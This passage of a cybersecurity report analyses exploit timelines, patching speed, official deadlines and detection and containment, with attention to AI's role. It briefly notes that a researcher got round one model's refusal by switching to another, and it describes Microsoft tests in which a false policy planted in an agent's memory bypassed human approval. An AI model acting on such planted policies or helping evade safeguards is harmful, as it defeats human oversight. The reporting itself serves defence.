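The two negative values need more caution. An attempt isn't a break-in, and the earliest activity that GreyNoise saw may have been only a search for vulnerable servers. The software behind it identified itself by the flaw's nickname and number five hours before the CVE record appeared. Whoever ran it may have learned the number from a leak, since PHP's developers had reserved it nine days earlier. Or a public advisory may already have included the number that morning, in which case the interval is negative only because the CVE record was late.

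By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws and two successes, both from the same attacker. The exploit's success rate can't be calculated from these counts, because many attempts may have hit sensors that weren't vulnerable or used code that didn't work. PHP2Shell would count as a zero-day in a database that records the first attempt, but a database that records the first confirmed success would show that owners had several days to patch.

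Reported times for some other flaws are shorter. Attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, began about 20 hours after a flaw became public, and attacks on the programming notebook Marimo began in under ten hours. These cases show that a defender can't count on having even a day. They are weak evidence of the typical delay, because people write about a flaw when the attack comes quickly.

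VulnCheck saw attackers break in through two Langflow flaws, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software. CISA had listed neither flaw, so Rapid7's method would leave both out of its time-to-exploit statistics.

### Whether AI caused the fall

Claw Times calls advanced AI models "a primary driver" of the shorter delays, citing their rapid progress on a software engineering benchmark between August 2024 and December 2025. Analytics Drift makes a stronger claim in its headline, *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It*, but Mandiant itself doesn't draw this conclusion. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to work faster, but that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

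The main problem with the claim is that most of the fall in Mandiant's mean came before 2024, when agents could do little of this work. The mean was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. It then fell to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. So 58 days of the 70-day fall, or 83%, came before 2024. Flashpoint's mean had also dropped from 745 days to 296 by 2023. Chatbots may have helped some attackers in 2023, but they can't explain a decline that began years earlier.

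A negative mean is particularly weak evidence that agents have become good at turning patches into exploits, because an attacker who strikes before a patch exists can't have learned about the flaw from it. Agents could still lower the mean by finding unknown flaws. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI, VulnCheck knew of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But researchers had found and reported most of these flaws, so the figure doesn't cover flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

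There are at least four other explanations for the fall.

Flashpoint emphasises the role of public exploit code. If a researcher publishes a working exploit along with the flaw, attackers can use it immediately. Flashpoint also cites leaked chats in which members of the BlackBasta ransomware group discussed 65 flaws, 54 of which were already known to be under attack. This shows that the group preferred proven flaws, but it doesn't show that public exploit code made attacks faster. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant analysed the 2023 flaws and found no consistent relationship between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

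Flashpoint's other explanation is mass scanning. Search engines for connected devices let an attacker find vulnerable systems across the internet in hours. That shortens the time between having an exploit and using it, and makes an attack more likely to reach someone's sensors soon after it begins.

Attackers may also be using more zero-days. Robinson (2025), in *Time to next exploit*, reports that the rate of zero-days later found to be under attack was 46% higher in the first five months of 2025 than in 2024, while the rate for all attacked flaws was 23% higher. A larger share of zero-days can lower the mean time from patch to attack even if no attacker gets faster. For example, if attackers use zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and N-days an average of 30 days after it, the mean falls from 10 days after the patch to 5 days before it when the share of zero-days rises from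 40% to 70%.

Finally, more people are looking for attacks, and they find them sooner. Garrity counted 118 organisations that were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw in 2025. One of them, CrowdSec, had become a source for VulnCheck only that year, and VulnCheck had also set up its own decoys. Rapid7 reports that exploited flaws in its category grew from seven in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Zero Day Clock lists 450 attacked flaws with 2022 CVE numbers, so Rapid7's seven must be far below the number attackers really used, and at least part of the growth must come from how people record attacks.

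Each of these causes should affect a different part of the data.

| Cause | What should get shorter or more common | What should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that write exploits | Delay from patch to first attack, even for flaws without public exploit code | Delay for flaws whose exploit was public from the start |
| Public exploit code | Delay for flaws with public code | Delay for flaws without it |
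| Mass scanning | Time from the first attack to widespread attacks | Time to build the first exploit |
| More use of zero-days | Share of flaws attacked before the patch | Delay for N-days |
| Better detection | Delays in databases that add new sensors | Delays on a fixed set of sensors |

The most useful test of whether agents are speeding up attacks would therefore measure the time from patch to first successful attack, using only N-days (already disclosed flaws) without public exploit code. It would compare flaws of the same age and use the same sensors throughout. Agents should shorten this time most for flaws that take people a long time to exploit, such as memory errors in browsers and operating systems, so a drop only for simple flaws would point to another cause.

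Gerlach cites a Google analysis in which attackers exploited 12% of N-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These shares match five, 12 and 23 of the 41 N-days that matthewnichols reports for 2023, so they probably describe attackers working mostly without agents and could serve as a baseline. With only 41 flaws, however, a rise in the first-day share from 12% to 20% would mean three more flaws, which could easily be chance.

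VulnCheck's count of attacks within 31 days held steady between 2024 and mid-2026, while agents improved enormously. This is the best evidence so far against a large effect of AI on early attacks, but it isn't conclusive. The count combines attacks on the first day with those on the thirtieth, and zero-days with N-days. It also stops in June 2026, two months before the PaperCut campaign. If many attackers adopted agents after that, the effect would appear first in flaws published in the second half of the year.

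Even a clear fall in that half-year wouldn't by itself show whether agents build exploits faster or attackers start sooner. To tell, researchers would need to know which attackers used AI and when they started work on a flaw. Data on a few dozen campaigns, some with agents and some without, would be enough.

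## How fast defenders patch

A disclosed flaw stays useful to attackers until system owners install the fix, and owners have recently become slower to do so. The median time to fully patch a flaw under known attack was 43 days in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

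### From a bug report to a restart

Developers first have to write a fix. In open-source projects, the fix is often visible in the public code some time before it is released. Companies then test the new version, install it on their machines and restart them.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers acknowledge the report | PHP2Shell | 28 days |
| Developers write and coordinate the fix | PHP2Shell | 30 days |
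| The fix waits in public code for a release | Firefox's JavaScript engine | 19 days (median) |
| The patch reaches 90% of a company's machines | Windows Autopatch | 7 days |
| Machines restart by force | Windows Autopatch | Day 11 |

The PHP times come from a Wiz timeline that Willison (2026) quotes. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, and the patches came out 58 days later. Those 58 days come before the patch gap, which starts when a fix becomes public. The rows in the table come from different products, so their total would not describe any real flaw.

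The 19-day figure for Firefox comes from the patches Anthropic used in its tests. Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If every fix went into the next weekly release, the average wait would be about three and a half days. That is much shorter, but it still leaves time for an attack. Epoch AI's agent needed as little as 12 hours, and it succeeded against six Firefox versions released about eight days apart.

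Windows fixes don't appear in public code before their release. Microsoft releases most of them on the second Tuesday of the month, with exceptions for the most urgent. Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' machines, then distributes them in stages, so a faulty patch should show up on the first machines. The seven days run only until machines receive the patch, and many patches take effect only after a restart. Someone who keeps postponing the restart can remain vulnerable until day 11.

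The day of the week a patch comes out also matters. WordPress released an urgent patch for its website software on Friday 17 July 2026. By Sunday, VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen proof-of-concept exploits, and by Monday its decoys had recorded attacks, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*. A company that waited until Monday to start testing the patch was therefore starting after exploits already existed.

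### What Verizon's figures measure

Verizon's patching data cover more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack. Organisations fully patched 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before.

Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws, so the 43-day median can't cover all of them. It probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching, which would mean they fully patched only about 13% of all the flaws within 43 days. Some of the flaws they hadn't finished patching may have joined the list too late in the year.

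*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median patching time of only nine days. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, which count each flaw on each machine separately. Verizon presumably counts a flaw as fully patched only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. If a company patches half its machines by day nine and the last one on day 43, both figures are correct. The nine-day figure is a better guide to how quickly a typical machine is patched, and the 43-day figure to how long an attacker can still find a way in.

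Abbasi also reports that the share of these machine-level flaws still open 28 days after CISA listed them rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. About 9% remained open with no sign of a fix. He argues that manual patching has reached its limit, because the number of such flaws in Qualys' data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

His own numbers are less discouraging. The backlog after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million, but fell from 45% to 35% of the total. Part of the growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. The total rose 78% in the last year, while the number of listed flaws that Verizon's median organisation had to patch rose 45%, from 11 to 16. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people can't keep up.

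Verizon attributes the slowdown to the larger number of flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in flaws found with AI, so AI probably had little to do with the slowdown. Verizon's press release (2026) still says that attackers' use of AI is shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours". The patching data can't support that claim, because they measure how fast defenders patch, not how fast attackers move.

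The workload has grown since then. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reports that Microsoft patched a record 570 flaws in one month and then about 620 in another. Many of these patches reach a company's machines in a single monthly update, so the work for owners grows less than the number of patches. Each separate product adds more work because it needs its own update.

Small websites can be much slower to patch than the organisations in Verizon's data. *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, found that only 14% of publicly visible WordPress sites had the latest WordPress patch and more than 70% ran outdated versions of PHP. The 14% depends on how recently that patch had come out, so the PHP figure is better evidence of long neglect.

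### How attacker speed becomes exposure

Suppose a company patches 90% of its machines at an even pace over $R$ days, and leaves the rest until later. The share still unpatched after $t$ days is

$$U(t) = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{t}{R}$$

for any $t$ up to $R$. After that, at most 10% are left.

| Exploit ready after | Unpatched, 7-day rollout | Unpatched, 1-day rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.5% | 96% |
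| 12 hours | 94% | 55% |
| 3 days | 61% | at most 10% |
| 7 days | 10% | at most 10% |
| 30 days | at most 10% | at most 10% |

With a seven-day rollout, an attacker who needs a month to get a working exploit finds at most 10% of the machines unpatched, while one who needs 12 hours finds 94%. Cutting the time from 12 hours to one adds only about six percentage points, because the company patches few machines in the first half-day. The average machine is open to the exploit for 3.4 days of the first week if the exploit takes 12 hours, and for 3.8 days if it takes one.

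The last few hours matter more if the company patches within a day. If an exploit is ready after one hour, 96% of machines are then still unpatched, instead of 55%. Faster patching therefore makes further gains in attackers' speed more dangerous, although defenders are still much safer than before.

Real rollouts don't proceed evenly. Xiao and colleagues write that at Autopatch's pace, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any machine received the patch. This took 18 hours, after which the formula gives 90% of machines unpatched, but the real figure would be 100%. Similarly, when a Firefox fix sits in public code for 19 days, practically all users are vulnerable for the whole period, so it matters little whether an attacker needs 12 hours or 12 days. With weekly releases, most attackers who need 12 days would be too late, but an agent that needs 12 hours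 would not.

An attacker still has to reach an unpatched machine to compromise it, but one may be enough. A company with 1,000 machines would have 100 left unpatched after a week. In Qualys' data, 35% of listed flaws were still open after four weeks, so even slow attackers have plenty of targets. Faster exploits make the biggest difference to organisations that patch within a week or two, because those that take months were already exposed to attackers who built their exploits by hand.

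### Rumours and embargoes

Developers have traditionally protected users through embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees not to publish it until the fix is ready. The usual embargo for the programming language OCaml is 90 days, according to its security team.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain OCaml's compiler, wrote in August 2026 that developers normally discuss a patch for a few days and release it within a week or two. In the case he described, his website started receiving probes for the type of flaw a patch fixed about ten minutes after the patch went up for discussion. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about AI, quotes the account and considers such speed incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

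Madhavapeddy also found that his own agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Schneier concludes that a rumour is enough to find a flaw. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This suggests that the safeguards on one company's model will not stop many attackers.

The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than the experiment. The patch was already public, so no embargo failed. Scanners also constantly test websites for common types of flaw, and some of the probes might have come anyway. The experiment is more worrying because it needed no patch. But Madhavapeddy knows OCaml very well and knew there was something to find. An outsider would also waste time on false rumours. Neither Willison nor Schneier reports how long the search took or how often it failed.

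PHP2Shell is a partial counterexample. Its embargo lasted 58 days, and the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws came four days before the patch. The flaws apparently stayed secret for about 54 days, though a careful attacker might have used them earlier undetected.

A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists several of Madhavapeddy's proposals. Projects could develop fixes in private and release new versions continuously. Companies that relay traffic for websites could also filter out attacks until owners install the patch. However, fewer people can check a fix that is developed in private. Continuous releases would probably help most with flaws like Firefox's, where the finished fix is public but users can't install it yet.

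Maintainers also have less time per flaw. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating, roughly one a day. Getting a CVE number now takes three to four weeks instead of two or three days, so he releases fixes without one. Owners whose tools track flaws by CVE number may not notice such a fix for weeks, while an attacker's agent can read the change immediately.

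### Official deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

- Can anyone reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those under known attack?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control?

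According to Cybersecurity Dive, the three-day limit applies to listed flaws on internet-facing systems if an attacker can automate the exploit or gain total control. If neither is true, agencies have two weeks. If the attacker can gain total control, agencies must also check for an existing break-in. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, explains that weekends count and that agencies can also meet the three-day limit by switching the system off or taking it off the internet. Other flaws can wait longer, in some cases until the next system upgrade.

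Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

India's guidance is nominally stricter. In May, the government's cybersecurity team, CERT-In, set a 12-hour target for dealing with flaws under attack on internet-facing systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*. But Mondaq notes that the guidance isn't backed by statutory rule-making power, and daily.dev describes the 12 hours as a goal for containing the threat on a few important systems. By that description, isolating a server would meet the target even without a patch.

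The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended in 2024 that organisations update internet-facing software within five days and operating systems within a week, according to The Stack. In May 2026, it told them to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws, The Record reports. NCSC New Zealand also advises patching frequently, starting with internet-facing systems.

| Authority | Flaws covered | Time allowed | Binding? |
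|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In, India | Under attack, internet-facing | 12 hours to patch or contain | No |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2021 | Exploit exists, internet-facing | 48 hours | No |
| CISA, US | Under attack, internet-facing, and automatable or giving total control | 3 days | Yes, for federal civilian agencies |
| NCSC, UK, 2024 | Internet-facing software, routine updates | 5 days | No |

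Short patching deadlines existed before capable AI agents. The October 2021 version of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches* (2011) already included the 48-hour deadline.

CISA's three days also start later than they seem to. On 21 October 2026, developers released patches for PHP, Node.js (server software) and Cisco's Expressway (a video-call system). *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) and *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) report the resulting deadlines.

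| Product | Patch | Federal deadline | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 29 October | 8 |
| Node.js | 21 October | 10 November | 20 |
| Cisco Expressway | 21 October | 23 November | 33 |

CISA listed the Cisco flaw only on 20 November, after a security firm had described a real intrusion. An agency could therefore meet the three-day deadline and still leave the system unpatched for more than a month after the fix came out. The rule should help most where patching is slowest. It does little against an attacker who has an exploit on the first day, unless agencies start patching before CISA lists the flaw. Few organisations do so consistently. In Qualys' data, owners had patched 12.1% of affected instances before the listing in 2025, down from 16.6% a year earlier.

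Agencies also need to know which deadline applies. CISA says it publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE, but Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8% of them. His company, VulnCheck, sells ratings for the rest. The gap may matter less for the three-day deadline, which applies only to listed flaws, because CISA has good reason to rate those first.

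### Should deadlines be shorter?

Deadlines should be shorter because, if an exploit can be ready within a day, a company that takes two weeks to patch leaves most of its machines open for much of that time. CISA expects to free up staff for this by letting less urgent work wait. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

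One reason to patch cautiously is that updates can do damage. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world without a staged rollout, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Patches also aren't always ready in time. Cybersecurity Dive points out that vendors sometimes need more than three days to write one, so an agency might have to disconnect a system it depends on.

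Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose that one patch in 200 would stop a company's business for a day, that three days of testing would catch the fault, and that a successful attack would stop the business for 20 days. Testing then prevents an average of 1/200 of a day of downtime per patch, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack during those three days is below 1 in 4,000.

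For an average flaw, the chance is probably much lower. Attackers had used roughly one in 300 new flaws by the day of publication. Even if one owner in 100 then fell victim within three days, the risk would be 1 in 30,000, so the company should test first. If the flaw is already under attack, the same assumption gives a risk of 1 in 100, and the company should patch at once. Skipping tests for every flaw would make sense only if agents made attacks on average flaws more than seven times as common. This is a good argument for deadlines like CISA's, which are short for a few flaws and long for most. However, the numbers are invented, and a hospital's would be very different.

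Defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose. If exploits become easier to build, attackers may start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort, and past attacks would then be a poor guide to which flaws they will use next.

Some equipment can't realistically be patched on a short deadline. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for the manufacturer. The NCSC's advice to update by default makes an exception for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Owners can still separate such devices from the internet and the rest of the network, so containment may be a more useful goal than patching for these devices.

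### Patches written by AI

AI can also write fixes. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and patched 43, taking about 45 minutes per patch on average. That average covers only submitted patches, and planted flaws may be easier to fix than real ones.

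Writing a patch in 45 minutes would speed up only part of the process. In the PHP case, 28 days passed before the acknowledgement and 30 days after it. Even if writing the fix took all of those 30 days, AI would have cut the total by only about half. It would not have shortened Firefox's 19 days, which began when the fix was finished.

Someone also has to check AI-drafted fixes, because a patch can stop one known attack and miss a variant, as PaperCut's first patch did. Craig-Wood uses AI tools to sort reports and draft fixes for rclone, but the work still takes a huge amount of his time. AI may save more time at later stages, for example by testing whether a patch breaks a company's own software, but owners would have to trust it with their working systems.

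### Removing whole classes of flaw

Xiao and colleagues consider reducing the number of flaws a more durable approach. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should use. In the Node.js flaw, for example, malformed compressed data could make the program write past the end of a buffer. Languages such as Rust prevent most such errors, so developers can remove many flaws at once by rewriting the most exposed components in one of them.

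Other protections leave the errors in place but make them harder to exploit. A shadow stack, for example, keeps a protected copy of a program's return addresses, so the processor can stop the program if an attacker has changed the originals. The NCSC also recommends CHERI, a processor design that limits which memory each part of a program can use. In the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, common protections cut the number of programs that GPT-5.6 exploited from 20 to two.

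Memory-safe languages could help a lot, since at least three of the five most common weaknesses on CISA's list, by Verizon's count, are memory errors. But rewriting old software takes a long time, and owners have to install the new version like any other update. Memory safety also doesn't protect against a built-in password, which was the problem in Cisco's Expressway. OCaml is a memory-safe language, and the probes that reached Madhavapeddy's website within ten minutes tested for a different kind of mistake.

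## How fast defenders detect and contain an intrusion

Even fast patching doesn't keep out attackers who use a zero-day or a stolen password. The harm they do depends on how soon defenders notice them and shut them out.

### Protection, detection and reaction

The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed measuring security in units of time. A system is secure if

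$$P > D + R$$

where $P$ is how long its protections hold out against an attacker, $D$ is the time defenders need to detect the attack and $R$ is the time they need to react and stop it. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with an ordinary window. The glass offers no real protection, so $P$ is zero. The alarm goes off after a second and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, which gives them 121 seconds to take what they can.

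On a computer network, $P$ roughly corresponds to the response window, the time from an intruder's first access to serious harm. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to reach and copy a company's customer data. Monitoring software raises an alarm after 10 minutes, and the staff need another 40 minutes to check the alarm and disconnect the machine.

| Change | Protection holds for | Detection + reaction | Result |
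|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 10 + 40 = 50 minutes | Intruder wins by 20 minutes |
| Instant detection | 30 minutes | 0 + 40 = 40 minutes | Intruder wins by 10 minutes |
| Faster reaction | 30 minutes | 10 + 15 = 25 minutes | Defenders win by 5 minutes |
| More obstacles | 60 minutes | 10 + 40 = 50 minutes | Defenders win by 10 minutes |
| Faster reaction, but an agent does the theft | 6 minutes | 10 + 15 = 25 minutes | Intruder wins by 19 minutes |

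Better detection alone can't stop the theft, because this company takes longer to react than the intruder takes to finish. It has to react in under 20 minutes, delay the intruder by more than 20 minutes, or do some of both. An agent that needs only six minutes would finish before the alarm goes off at ten minutes, so even an instant reaction would come too late.

Schwartau recommended concentrating on detection and reaction, because defenders can't measure how long a protection will last. But reaction times vary, and an attacker can choose a time when defenders are slow to react. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked his own Ethiopian Airlines flight and landed it in Geneva at about six in the morning. The Swiss air force sent no jets to escort it, because it did not operate before eight on weekdays. A company that reacts in 15 minutes by day and three hours by night is similarly exposed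 to an attacker who strikes at night.

Outside help may also be slow to arrive. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms lack the staff to take on new customers and blame a rise in AI-assisted attacks, though other firms disagree.

### How quickly intruders move

CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time of financially motivated attackers at 29 minutes in 2025. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives averages of 48 minutes for 2024 and 98 minutes for 2021. The average fell by about 40% from 2024 to 2025, which CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed. Almost three-quarters of the fall since 2021 had happened by 2024, when AI agents were much weaker.

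The 29-minute average covers intrusions with and without AI. CrowdStrike (2026) also reports an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but some of these adversaries may use it only to write deceptive emails. The average also can't include intruders who never reached a second system, including those defenders stopped in time.

The hand-off between criminal groups has shortened much more. The median time from a break-in to a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. The group that breaks in now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so there is little left to hand over. Criminals can do this by cooperating, without AI. It still hurts defenders, who used to have most of a working day to clean up a harmless-looking infection before anyone dangerous arrived.

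Microsoft makes the strongest claim about AI. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports from the company's yearly security study that AI has shortened data theft, the search for credentials and lateral movement "from days to minutes". Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), a web summary of the same study, describes parts of an attack shrinking from days to seconds. Minutes and seconds differ by a factor of 60, so these phrases are best read as descriptions of the trend rather than measurements. Microsoft (2026) also says that attacks orchestrated by AI remain rare and that people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions. In its fastest example of a whole attack, a group it calls Storm-1175 went from exploiting a flaw to launching ransomware in as little as 24 hours.

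| Measure | Start and end | Latest figure | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | First access to movement onto another system | Mean 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Includes attacks without AI |
| Hand-off (Kutscher) | First access to takeover by a second group | Median 22 seconds | Mainly due to tools installed in advance |
| Activity after a break-in (Coker) | Different for each activity | "From days to minutes" | Microsoft credits AI |
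| Storm-1175 (Microsoft) | Exploit to ransomware | 24 hours at the fastest | Unknown |

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access to detection. The median in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives 122 days for espionage cases.

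Mandiant's 14 days is about 700 times CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, but the ratio doesn't measure how far defenders lag behind attackers, because the two figures describe different intrusions. Mandiant works for organisations that need help with a breach, and a company whose software shuts out an intruder after five minutes seldom needs that help. Mandiant attributes the latest rise in its figure largely to long espionage operations and to North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. These workers start with legitimate accounts, so there may be no break-in to notice.

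Faster attacks can shorten dwell time even if defenders are no better at detecting them. Dwell time ends when a ransomware gang reveals itself by leaving a ransom note. If the gang leaves the note after one day instead of ten, dwell time falls by nine days although the defenders noticed nothing. This may explain part of the drop from the 2015 median of 146 days, which Kutscher's study cites alongside the current median. In 2025, victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases and heard about it from an outsider in 34%. Many of the rest probably heard from the attacker.

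Some intruders also stay hidden in devices at the edge of the network, such as routers, because these usually lack standard monitoring. AI that sorts alerts faster won't find these intruders if no device produces an alert.

### Automatic isolation

Dwell time ends at detection, so it doesn't include the time needed for containment. Software can shorten containment by cutting a suspicious machine's connections to the rest of the network before a person has looked at the alarm.

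How much this helps depends on how fast intruders are. If breakout times follow an exponential distribution, which is only an assumption, the defenders would beat the following shares of intruders:

| Time to detect and isolate | Stopped before breakout, 29-minute average | Stopped before breakout, 5-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 82% |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 5% |
| 40 minutes | 25% | less than 0.1% |

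A well-staffed team that needs 15 minutes to respond would still stop most intruders at the current average time. If agents cut that average to five minutes, the team would be almost useless, but automatic isolation within a minute would still stop most intruders.

Much of the field evidence comes from companies that sell such software. Microsoft says its AI defences have helped cut response times from hours to seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. Microsoft (2025) describes a ransomware attack that defenders stopped in under two minutes. Responses this fast would be enough for the company in the worked example. But neither a response time nor a single success shows how often the software misses an intruder or isolates a machine that nobody has attacked.

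Defending agents failed in two ways in the cyber-range tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. One agent noticed the attacker early but barely delayed the attack, and others made the servers unreachable for everyone. There were too few runs to estimate an error rate, but they show that a fast reaction can be useless or do as much damage as an attack.

Even a low error rate can cause many wrong isolations, because real intruders are rare. Suppose monitoring software examines 1,000 suspicious events a day and only one comes from a real intruder. The software isolates the machine in 99% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones. It therefore isolates about ten uncompromised machines for every intruder it catches, and only about 9% of isolations are justified.

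Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine. Let $C$ be the cost of wrongly cutting it off and $L$ the damage a real intruder would do while a person checks the alarm. Immediate isolation is worthwhile if the probability $p$ of a real intruder satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If an intruder would make the company lose 5,000 working hours and wrongly isolating a laptop would waste half an hour, isolating it is worthwhile when the probability of an intrusion is above 0.01%. If the machine is a server that 2,000 people need, the same half-hour would waste 1,000 working hours, and the threshold is 17%. If the probability is 9%, the software should isolate the laptop at once and ask a person about the server. But if faster attackers could do 50,000 hours' worth of damage before anyone checked, the server's threshold would fall to 2%, and the software should isolate the server without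 waiting for a person.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is wary of going that far. He argues that attackers can automate more freely because they can easily tell whether an exploit worked (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often can't tell whether an action helped, and they act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business. He therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. The NCSC suggests deciding what to automate by looking at an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop does well on most of these criteria because it affects one person and takes minutes to undo, while shutting down the system that everyone uses to log in does badly.

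Chismon thinks AI agents are not yet ready to be relied on for defence. He doesn't oppose them in principle, and the NCSC is building a system of defensive agents for government networks. The invented numbers above partly support his view, since they make a person's judgement the better choice for the most important machines. They also show that waiting for a person becomes the worse choice when the damage done during the wait exceeds the damage from false alarms.

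Asking a human to approve an AI agent's actions can also fail as a safeguard, as Microsoft reports happened in some of its own attack tests. In one type of case, a false policy in the agent's memory bypassed the approval requests. A defending agent that can shut down servers would be an obvious target for the same attack.

### Defences that do not depend on speed

Some defences work however fast the intruder is. If an office network has no connection to the machines that run a factory, an agent in the office network can't reach them by working faster. In Schwartau's inequality, $P$ for that route is so large that $D$ and $R$ hardly matter. But a single forgotten connection for a maintenance company can undo the separation.

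Limited privileges reduce what an intruder gains from each machine or account. Some PaperCut victims lost their whole domain within minutes because the print server already had administrator rights over it. Microsoft found the same problem in its own attack tests, describing it as "too much standing access, too loosely enforced" (quoted in Coker). Standing access means rights that an account keeps even when its owner isn't using them. If an administrator needs full rights for two hours a week, granting them only for those two hours instead of all 168 removes almost 99% of the time in which an intruder could use them. An intruder could still succeed by waiting for the next two-hour window, but would lose the advantage of speed.

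Microsoft also recommends tiered administration, in which the most powerful accounts never log in to ordinary machines. An intruder who controls an employee's laptop then can't find an administrator's credentials on it.

Companies can also block the ways in. In Microsoft's data for July 2025 to June 2026, 24% of incidents began with the exploitation of a system open to the internet and 23% with phishing. Taking a system off the internet stops outsiders from attacking it directly, however long its owner takes to patch it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, makes a stolen password much less useful. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft credits it with preventing more than 99% of unauthorised access attempts. That figure probably overstates the protection against a determined intruder, since many of those attempts are likely to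 be crude password guessing.

These barriers don't depend on reaction time, but they can still fail against an attacker skilled enough to find a mistake in them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's hardest range had no planted flaw. The two models that beat it had to find their own way through, which is more worrying than success on a range with a built-in path. The NCSC responded on 1 December by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

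If the barriers fail, backups limit the damage. The National CIO Review notes that some attackers deliberately remove the victim's means of recovery, so at least one copy has to be kept where the intruder can't reach or delete it.

### The NCSC's November finding

The best official account of recent AI-assisted attacks is NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), which reports "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined cheap AI models with software written for authorised security tests, and the results ranged from outages to compromised systems.

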